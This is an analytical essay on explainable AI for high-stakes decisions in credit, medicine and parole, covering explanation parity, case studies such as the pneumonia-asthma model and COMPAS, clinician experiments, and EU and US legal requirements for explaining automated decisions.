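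Zerilli reserves deeper explanations for repairs, improvements and cases where the brief explanation predicts badly, and so can accept most of the argument about faulty designs. The argument about uninterpretable features is weaker. For Dennett, a belief is a pattern in what a system does, so it need not match any single internal feature. We could predict a network's labels by saying that it takes snow as a sign of wolves, even if nobody could interpret its units. If no such belief predicts the output, a description of the design may not explain it either. A patient who learns how many layers a network has, and which scans its developers trained it on, still won't know why it labelled their scan "tumour". This may be a better reason for a hospital to avoid relying on the network than to publish its design.

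### One error copied across many cases

One argument for requiring more explanation from machines is that a single model can assess everyone who applies to a bank. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some human decisions affect as many people, since a supreme court's ruling can bind a whole country. They would hold both to a high standard because the stakes are high. By that reasoning, a model that replaces a hundred loan officers should meet a higher standard than any one of those officers did.

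Suppose each of the hundred officers assesses 1,000 applications a year, a tenth of them from people with exactly one missed payment. If each officer has a 5% chance of treating such people unfairly, then on average five officers do so, and they harm 500 applicants a year. A single model with the same 5% chance also harms 500 applicants a year on average, but it has a 95% chance of harming nobody and a 5% chance of harming all 10,000.

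Copying therefore doesn't increase the expected harm. It does make each check more useful, because one thorough examination of the model can protect as many people as a hundred examinations of officers. It also removes a remedy. An applicant whom one officer treats unfairly may do better with another, but going to another branch doesn't help when every branch runs the same model.

The best reply is that copying also makes errors easier to fix, because engineers can correct the model once, while a hundred officers would each have to change their habits. This is true, but somebody has to find the error first, so scale is a good reason for auditors to study a model more closely than they would an officer, though not for sending each applicant a longer letter.

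### Somebody to answer for the decision

An applicant can ask a bank officer a further question, or mention that they were in hospital when the payments fell due, and the bank can dismiss an officer who behaves badly. None of this is possible with a model. Zerilli and colleagues reply that penalties exist to restrain human motives that can lead people astray, and that a machine has no such motives. They also doubt that having to justify a decision to others makes the justification good. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people were more willing to let someone go ahead of them at a photocopier if the request included "because I have to make copies", which gives no real reason.

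Their reply about penalties covers only part of what people want from a responsible person. An applicant also wants someone who will listen, admit a mistake and put it right. A better reply is that the bank is still responsible and can appoint an employee with the power to reverse the model's decisions. But that employee has to know which facts the model used and what would have changed its output. An officer answers for decisions he or she made, but an employee who answers for a model's decisions has to get this knowledge from the bank, so the bank needs a fuller explanation than the applicant does.

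### Running the case again

An officer can't judge the same application twice as if for the first time, because the officer will remember it. This is why Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups of students, and couldn't tell which students the word pairs had influenced. With a fixed model, the bank can rerun the applicant's form with fewer missed payments and find out whether the missed payments changed the decision in this one case. Probing a person so thoroughly would also be intrusive, and Günther and Kasirzadeh note that people have a right to privacy that machines lack.

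In 2019 Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. The fact that tests on an algorithm can be repeated is a strong argument that they can be, at least for questions about what would have changed an output. The best reply is that information can be easy to get and still unhelpful. If a bank sent out a thousand test results, an applicant would struggle to find the one that matters, and dishonest applicants could use the results to work out what to write on the form. These are good reasons to limit what a bank sends out, but not to stop auditors from running the tests.

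To repeat a case, the bank also has to keep the version of the model it used, since an updated one may give a different answer. If the model is a language model whose output varies from run to run, the bank has to run each version of the form many times and compare the refusal rates.

### What survives without parity

Parity is a reasonable starting point for what to tell the person affected, but the arguments from design faults, copying and repeatable tests show that it shouldn't limit what auditors and engineers can demand. Much of the intentional view still holds, because Zerilli's case for brief, predictive explanations doesn't depend on parity. But the stronger claim from 2019, that intentional explanations should be preferred to accounts of a tool's inner workings, doesn't hold as a general rule.

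Even the later defence relies on parity at one point, because Zerilli's benchmark for predictive accuracy is how well officials explain their own decisions. Without parity, that benchmark needs another justification, such as the harm to an applicant who acts on a wrong explanation.

Neither side cites a direct comparison of officers' reasons with explanations of models, but researchers could make one. Suppose 100 officers see the declined applicant's form, 80 refuse the loan, and 60 of those blame the missed payments. Another 100 similar officers see the same form, but with only one missed payment. If the missed payments were decisive for all 60, refusals should fall to 20 or fewer. If 50 officers still refuse, the missed payments were decisive for at most 30 of the 60, assuming that a better record never makes an officer less willing to lend. The researchers could then run the same forms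 through a model, use an explanation tool to identify the decisive feature in each refusal, and count how often changing that feature reverses the decision. They could also give people either the officers' reasons or the tool's explanations and test which helped them more in predicting decisions on new forms.

Such a study would test whether opaque systems are as transparent as people, but it wouldn't answer Hill. To answer Hill, researchers would have to measure how often models make errors that no experienced officer would make, and how much those errors vary from one model to the next. If models fail in much the same ways as people, Hill's reason for demanding more of them would be much weaker, but the arguments from copying and repeatable tests would be unaffected.

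## Which explanations suit high-stakes classification

People ask about the same prediction for different reasons, so a true explanation can be useless to some of them. When a bank uses a model to decide on loans and refuses one, an applicant who suspects a mistake wants grounds for a complaint, while one who accepts the refusal wants to know how to get a loan next time. An auditor checks whether the bank treats some group unfairly. A loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model's output, and an engineer may have to repair the model.

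| Need | Explanations that can meet it | Explanations that cannot meet it alone | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | The inputs used, tests of what a correction would change, and the institution's reasons for its rule | A simpler model that only predicts the outputs | A complaint fails if it concerns a feature the model never used |
| Changing the outcome | A causal explanation that covers the person's life as well as the model | The nearest counterfactual | Changing one feature in real life can change others |
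| Checking for discrimination | Comparisons between groups, and facts about the label, features and training data | An explanation of a single prediction | Each refusal can look reasonable even if the overall pattern is unfair |
| Deciding whether to rely on a prediction | Test results for similar cases, and causes in the world that support or undermine the prediction | A heat map or a list of influential features | A model can use a feature consistently and still be wrong about this case |
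| Repairing the system | The mechanism, the design, and any mathematical limits on what a repair can do | A belief or goal ascribed to the system | An engineer has to know which part to change |

### Credit

Suppose a clerk entered the applicant's years at the address as 2 when the true figure is 5. The applicant can spot the error in a list of the inputs, but correcting it only raises the score from −3.6 to −3, and the bank still refuses. If the clerk had typed 3 missed payments instead of 1, the correction would raise the score to 0.4 and reverse the decision. The applicant therefore needs the list of inputs to find an error and a test on the real model to learn whether the error changed the decision.

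Even both together leave out some good grounds for complaint. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) argues that people who want to contest a decision need the feature values used, a limited number of tries at running the model on other inputs, a way to submit further information, and facts about *predictive multiplicity*, which occurs when several models are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose the bank's old formula, which excused the first three missed payments, and its new one each predict repayment correctly for 90 of 100 past borrowers. The old formula would have approved the applicant, who could then argue that the refusal depended on a choice between two equally accurate formulas. No description of the new formula would reveal this.

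These demands have drawbacks. People might submit dishonest forms, which is a reason to limit the number of tries. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* concedes that responding to every piece of additional information could burden the decision maker.

An applicant who wants a different outcome needs to know more than the formula. Real changes can have side effects, as in the case of the applicant who moves house for a better-paid job, and the score also depends on how the bank fills in the form. Suppose the bank counts only missed payments from the last five years, and two of the applicant's three are more than four years old. After waiting a year, the applicant would have one missed payment on the form and three years at the address, and would score 4 − 0 + 0.6 − 4 = 0.6. "With one missed payment, you would have been approved" is true, but it sounds like a statement about a past that nobody can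 change. The useful advice is to wait a year, and that depends on the five-year limit, which isn't in the formula.

An auditor looking for discrimination might start with time at the address. Someone with an income of 35 and no missed payments needs two and a half years at the address to reach 0. Suppose renters and homeowners with that income and record repay equally reliably, but 60% of the renters and 20% of the homeowners have moved in the last two and a half years. The bank then refuses the renters at three times the rate of the homeowners. Each refused renter could receive a letter that accurately gives a short time at the address as the reason, but none of the letters would show the difference in refusal rates.

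Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, argues that in public services, explaining why someone was refused benefits may not reveal bias in the data or the influence of the company that supplied the system. Smith wants public monitoring and more citizen involvement alongside technical tools.

Repairing this fault takes some knowledge of the formula. Deleting the term for years at the address can't help anyone, because that term only adds points. Renters with an income of 35 would still score −0.5, and homeowners with the same income and record would now be refused as well. To help the renters, an engineer would also have to raise the fixed term, for example from −4 to −3.5. The bank would then accept some other people it used to refuse, and it would have to check whether they repay.

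### Medicine

In a well-known case from the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) reports that, on one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 on a common measure of accuracy and a logistic regression scored 0.77. The score is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. But another model, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

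The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The researchers chose the logistic regression because they judged the neural network too risky. It might have learned the same pattern, or similar ones that nobody had noticed.

Suppose 10% of patients without asthma die, but only 5% of those with asthma do, because they receive intensive care. At home, 20% of the patients with asthma would die. A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly rate patients with asthma as being at lower risk. If the hospital then sends them home, their death rate will rise from 5% to 20%.

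A test set from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem, because patients with asthma received intensive care there too. This matters for a dispute described by Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*. Alex John London argues that medicine often succeeds with well-tested associations whose causes nobody understands, so hospitals should put accuracy before explanation. Christian Herzog, and later Florian Boge and Axel Mosig, reply that accuracy alone can't justify trust, and Boge and Mosig want explanations that scientists can test as causal hypotheses. London could answer that the pneumonia model wasn't properly tested, since a trial of the model in use would have exposed the fault. That is true, but a trial might expose it through the deaths of patients, whereas a doctor who sees the asthma rule can object before any patient is sent home.

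A counterfactual statement about the model, "Without asthma, this patient's predicted risk would be higher", is correct and would alert a doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous, but it wouldn't explain the strange pattern. That requires a design explanation (the model learned to predict deaths under the care that patients had actually received) and a cause in the world (intensive care saved many of the patients with asthma), neither of which is visible in the network's weights.

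To repair the fault, Caruana and colleagues used a model that adds together a separate curve for each feature and terms for some pairs of features. They trained it on data from 14,199 patients and again found that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Experts can see the model's asthma term and change it. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining is less reliable, because the model may pick up the same pattern from a related feature, such as the patient's medicines. The case supports Rudin's preference for readable models, at least where the data consist of meaningful features.

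Mattioli and Pelillo draw three principles from the philosophy of medicine: an explanation must support intervention, it must suit its recipient, and researchers must test whether it leads to justified trust. They argue that medicine has more than one concept of cause. An emergency doctor looks for an immediate cause that treatment can change, whereas a specialist in prevention looks at diet or inherited risk. They also discuss Federica Russo and Jon Williamson's view that a causal claim in medicine needs evidence of both a statistical dependence and a mechanism that could produce it. The asthma pattern was a statistical dependence, but there was no bodily mechanism by which asthma would protect people from pneumonia.

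Mattioli and Pelillo compare two ways of explaining a diagnosis from an image. A breast-cancer classifier came with heat maps, which show the parts of a mammogram that correlate with the output but not why they would support a diagnosis. GANterfactual, a system for chest X-rays, generates a slightly altered X-ray that would have led to a different diagnosis. Mattioli and Pelillo consider the altered X-ray more useful to clinicians because it shows changes sufficient to alter the output.

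The altered X-ray is a better explanation of the *model*, but it doesn't meet their own requirement that explanations support intervention. It shows what would change the label, but a doctor treating the patient needs to know what would change the disease. For example, the asthma model's counterfactuals were accurate but would have supported the wrong treatment. The GANterfactual study also tested people without medical training, so it can't show whether the images help doctors.

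### Parole

A prisoner who contests a risk score may be disputing an entry on the form, the effect of that entry, the use of some factor at all, or the weight the parole board gave the score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler describes how a New York board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez despite his excellent record of rehabilitation. He found a mistake in one of the answers behind his COMPAS score, but he couldn't show how much it had mattered because the company that made COMPAS kept the weights secret.

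American courts have not always seen this as a problem. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing, as long as the score wasn't decisive and came with written warnings. The court noted that the defendant, Eric Loomis, could check that the questions and answers on his report were accurate. Rodríguez's case shows why checking the answers isn't enough. He had found which answer was wrong, but he also needed to know what the score would have been with the right one.

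A prisoner could learn which entry to check from the beliefs that Zerilli ascribed to a parole network, but not whether correcting that entry would change the score. The parole authority can find out by running the corrected form through the network, without publishing its weights.

Many predictors of reoffending, such as age at first arrest, are in the past and can't be changed, so it is often impossible to tell a prisoner how to get a better score. The explanation "If you had been 25 at your first arrest, your score would have been low" can still help a prisoner who really was 25 but whose age was recorded wrongly. It can also support an argument that the board should give less weight to things a prisoner can no longer affect.

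Some objections are to using statistics at all. Kasirzadeh describes Mr Coella, a 96-year-old man charged with speeding in a school zone in Rhode Island. He told the judge that he had been driving his disabled son, who had cancer, to the doctor. The judge called him "a good man" and dismissed the case. Kasirzadeh doubts that anyone could turn such a judgement into measurable features for a network to learn. A prisoner with an unusual history could similarly object that figures about other people shouldn't decide the case. Explaining the score helps with this objection only by showing what the form left out.

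### Reasons, values and stakeholders

Kasirzadeh thinks no single kind of explanation is enough when a decision has serious consequences. Kasirzadeh's framework has three parts. The *reasons* are the six kinds of explanation that Kasirzadeh applied to Nora's rejection. The *values* are the ethical and social judgments that each kind depends on, and the *stakeholders* are the people who want explanations or have to evaluate them.

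Building and explaining a classifier both involve value judgments. Whoever chooses the features decides what matters about a person and what can be measured. Whoever collects the training data decides which people the system learns from and how much evidence is enough. Whoever explains a decision by comparing candidates chooses whom to compare. Kasirzadeh warns that a company could say, "With John's age and salary, you would have got the credit card," and so hide the factors that mattered more.

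The stakeholders include the people subject to a system's decisions, those whose data it learned from, those who create, operate or examine it, and those who act on its output. Kasirzadeh adds philosophers, social scientists and other critics who can question the values behind the system. Not everyone needs all six kinds of explanation, and a program that sorts pictures of dogs by breed for fun may need few or none. For hiring or parole, Kasirzadeh prefers a "maximalist" approach that keeps all six available.

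One of Kasirzadeh's examples does not clearly separate explaining a decision from justifying it. Kasirzadeh says that if the system rejected Nora because she is a woman, this isn't a good explanation, even if it is true and she understands it, because the law and ethics forbid the use of gender. The company's reason for rejecting her is bad, but the explanation is excellent for Nora, since it gives her grounds for a lawsuit. Rating the explanation poorly would favour the company.

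Zerilli's minimal standard, an explanation that is brief and predicts well, seems to conflict much less with Kasirzadeh's approach if the two are meant for different people. Nora can get a short answer, while an auditor gets the loss function and the training data. The two still conflict when the design is at fault and the person affected has no way to know it. For the health-care algorithm, "You have had few treatments" could have met Zerilli's standard and still left a sick patient unaware that the label was the problem. The standard works for such a patient only if someone else has examined the design and can act on what they found.

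Kasirzadeh's framework allows people to shorten the list of explanations when they have good reasons, but it doesn't rank the explanations for a regulator with a limited budget. For the health-care algorithm, one fact about the label was more useful than any number of accurate statements about patients' features.

### Whether higher stakes call for more explanation

Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*. The more harm an error would cause, the more evidence one should ask for. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, applies this to scientists who use opaque models to understand the world. Sullivan argues that greater inductive risk calls for stricter checks of the model against outside evidence and more transparency about the model's inferences.

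The pneumonia model illustrates both demands. Stricter outside checks would include a comparison with patients who received different care, and more transparency would reveal the inference from asthma to low risk. If a film recommendation relied on an equally odd inference, it would harm nobody, so few people would look for the inference.

Applying the argument to individual decisions also requires assuming that explanations help people find errors. Suppose a model is wrong about 50 of every 1,000 patients, and explanations let doctors catch one in ten of those errors, preventing five. But if the explanations also lead doctors to reject 1% of the 950 correct predictions, they cause nine or ten new errors. If every error does the same harm, the explanations do more harm than good, and the net harm grows with the stakes. The case for explaining each prediction therefore depends on how people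 use explanations, which researchers can measure.

### Experiments on catching wrong predictions

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For some patients, the clinicians also saw a model's predictions, with or without a heat map on the chest X-ray. Some models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

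| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians who most needed a warning therefore got little help. The experiment tested only heat maps, and a sentence such as "This model raises the risk of pneumonia for everyone over 80" might have helped more.

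Readable models can also make people worse at noticing mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people, many of whom estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula and its predictions, while others saw only the same predictions. People who saw a formula with few features were better at predicting the model's output, but no better at following the model when it would have helped them. People who saw the formula were also worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, which the researchers suspected was due to information overload.

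This result counts against showing users the formula with every prediction and expecting them to catch errors. It doesn't undermine Rudin's case for readable models, because an auditor can take the time to study a formula and find faults that a busy user would miss.

A more recent study suggests that averages can hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Angus Nicolson and colleagues (2025) asked sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's predictions made their estimates more accurate. Adding explanations that compared the image with typical examples did not improve accuracy significantly further in statistical terms, and some sonographers did worse with the explanations than without them.

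The students who judged the wolf classifier did much better, but their task was easier. They judged the classifier as a whole rather than a single diagnosis, and anyone can see that snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf. A heat map over a lung gives a doctor no such obvious clue, because a good model should also rely on that part of the image.

None of these experiments asked anyone to contest a decision. To test which explanations help people do so, researchers could give them a set of refusals, some based on a wrong entry, and vary whether the explanation is a list of inputs, a counterfactual, or a set of feature scores. They could then count both the justified complaints and the complaints about entries that were correct or made no difference. An explanation that merely made people complain more would also raise the second count.

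### What the law requires

Legislators mostly wrote their rules to help people contest decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires and decisions to which the person consents, but in both cases the person can still ask for human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

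Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information she received suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment had found the opposite.

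An expert for the Austrian court had proposed that the company disclose CK's data, the formula, the value given to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after, so that CK could check the result. The Court of Justice instead required the company to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a concise and easily understood form. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, and the company cannot refuse to explain the system because it is complex. The Austrian court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how much different data about her would have changed the result.

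In terms of the five views, the ruling allows counterfactual explanations but rejects a full mechanism as an answer to the person affected. It also requires explanations to be faithful, and a simple model that usually agreed with the company's scores wouldn't describe what the company "actually applied". The loan formula might be short enough to count as an explanation, but a million weights wouldn't be. A company that invokes a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

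The word "solely" limits the reach of Article 22, but less than it might seem. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the same court held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a credit agency's score can itself be the decision if the lender gives it a determining role. From 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive goes further, covering any creditworthiness assessment that *involves* automated processing of personal data. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation, human intervention and a review.

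The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft by the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the change. The Council agreed its position on the package in October 2026, ahead of three-way negotiations with the other institutions (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until the institutions adopt a final text, Articles 15 and 22 apply as they stand.

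Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness. Someone significantly harmed by such a decision can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article also applies when a human makes the final decision. It requires the institution to explain how it used the model's output and its main reasons for the decision, which an explanation of the output alone would not cover. For example, a parole board that overruled a low score would have to explain its own decision, not just the score.

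The status of Article 86 is less clear since an amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, postpones the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but only those in the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, says obligations the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates, which for Article 86 means 2 August 2026.

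The right may have little effect before December 2027. The rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that it doesn't yet have a high-risk system. It could also cite Article 111, which generally exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which the amendment leaves in place. People may also not know that a high-risk system was involved, because the duty to tell them, in Article 26(11), is also postponed.

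American law takes a narrower approach to credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. According to the rule's official commentary, the reasons must be factors the system scored, but the lender needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can list "length of residence" without adding that the stay was too short.

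The commentary also describes ways to choose the reasons, including a contrastive one. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose some of the people who only just passed are like C, with an income of 80, three missed payments and two years at the address, and the others have an income of 25, no missed payments and ten years at the address. The table gives the applicant's shortfall in points.

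| People who only just passed | Income | Missed payments | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half are like C | 1.25 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Three quarters are like C | 2.6 | 1 | 0.4 |

The main reason changes from missed payments to income, even though the formula and the applicant's form stay the same. The regulator accepts such a comparison, but this settles only part of the question of which foil to use. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) extends the comparison to complex models, in which points don't simply add up. It swaps groups of features between the applicant and approved applicants, uses Shapley values to divide the gap in score among those groups, and averages the results. The method accounts exactly for the gap, but doesn't check whether the mixtures of features it creates are plausible.

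| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Kind of explanation it implies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | In force, with changes under negotiation | A faithful account of how the person's data led to the result, which may be counterfactual |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Applies from 20 November 2026 | The logic of the credit assessment, in terms a consumer can follow |
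| AI Act, Article 86 | Applies from 2 August 2026 on its wording, but its effect before December 2027 is uncertain | The system's role in the decision and the institution's main reasons |
| US Regulation B | In force | The few factors that counted most, often by contrast with approved applicants |

An explanation can satisfy these laws without being useful to the person who receives it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale with the point that an accurate list of factors isn't meaningful to someone who can't use it to contest or correct anything. It adds that people in India may have to read the explanation in a second language on a basic phone.

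*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, which is to accompany each explanation with a plain statement of what people can and can't conclude from it, based on mathematical guarantees about the method. A card for the declined applicant might say that, with one missed payment and the same income and address, the application would have been approved under the current formula. It would also say that this doesn't guarantee approval of future applications, and that other changes might also have led to approval. For a medical model explained by SHAP, the paper also proposes showing doctors several explanations of the same prediction so they can see how stable the explanations are.

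A card can prevent misunderstandings, but it can't justify the bank's rule. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that the law should ask for justifiable systems instead of explainable ones, because explanations of an algorithm ignore the social setting in which institutions use it. An applicant who accepts every number on the form may still think it wrong to count years at an address. To answer that complaint, the bank would have to produce evidence that people who have just moved repay less often, and defend counting a recent move against someone who has always paid on time.
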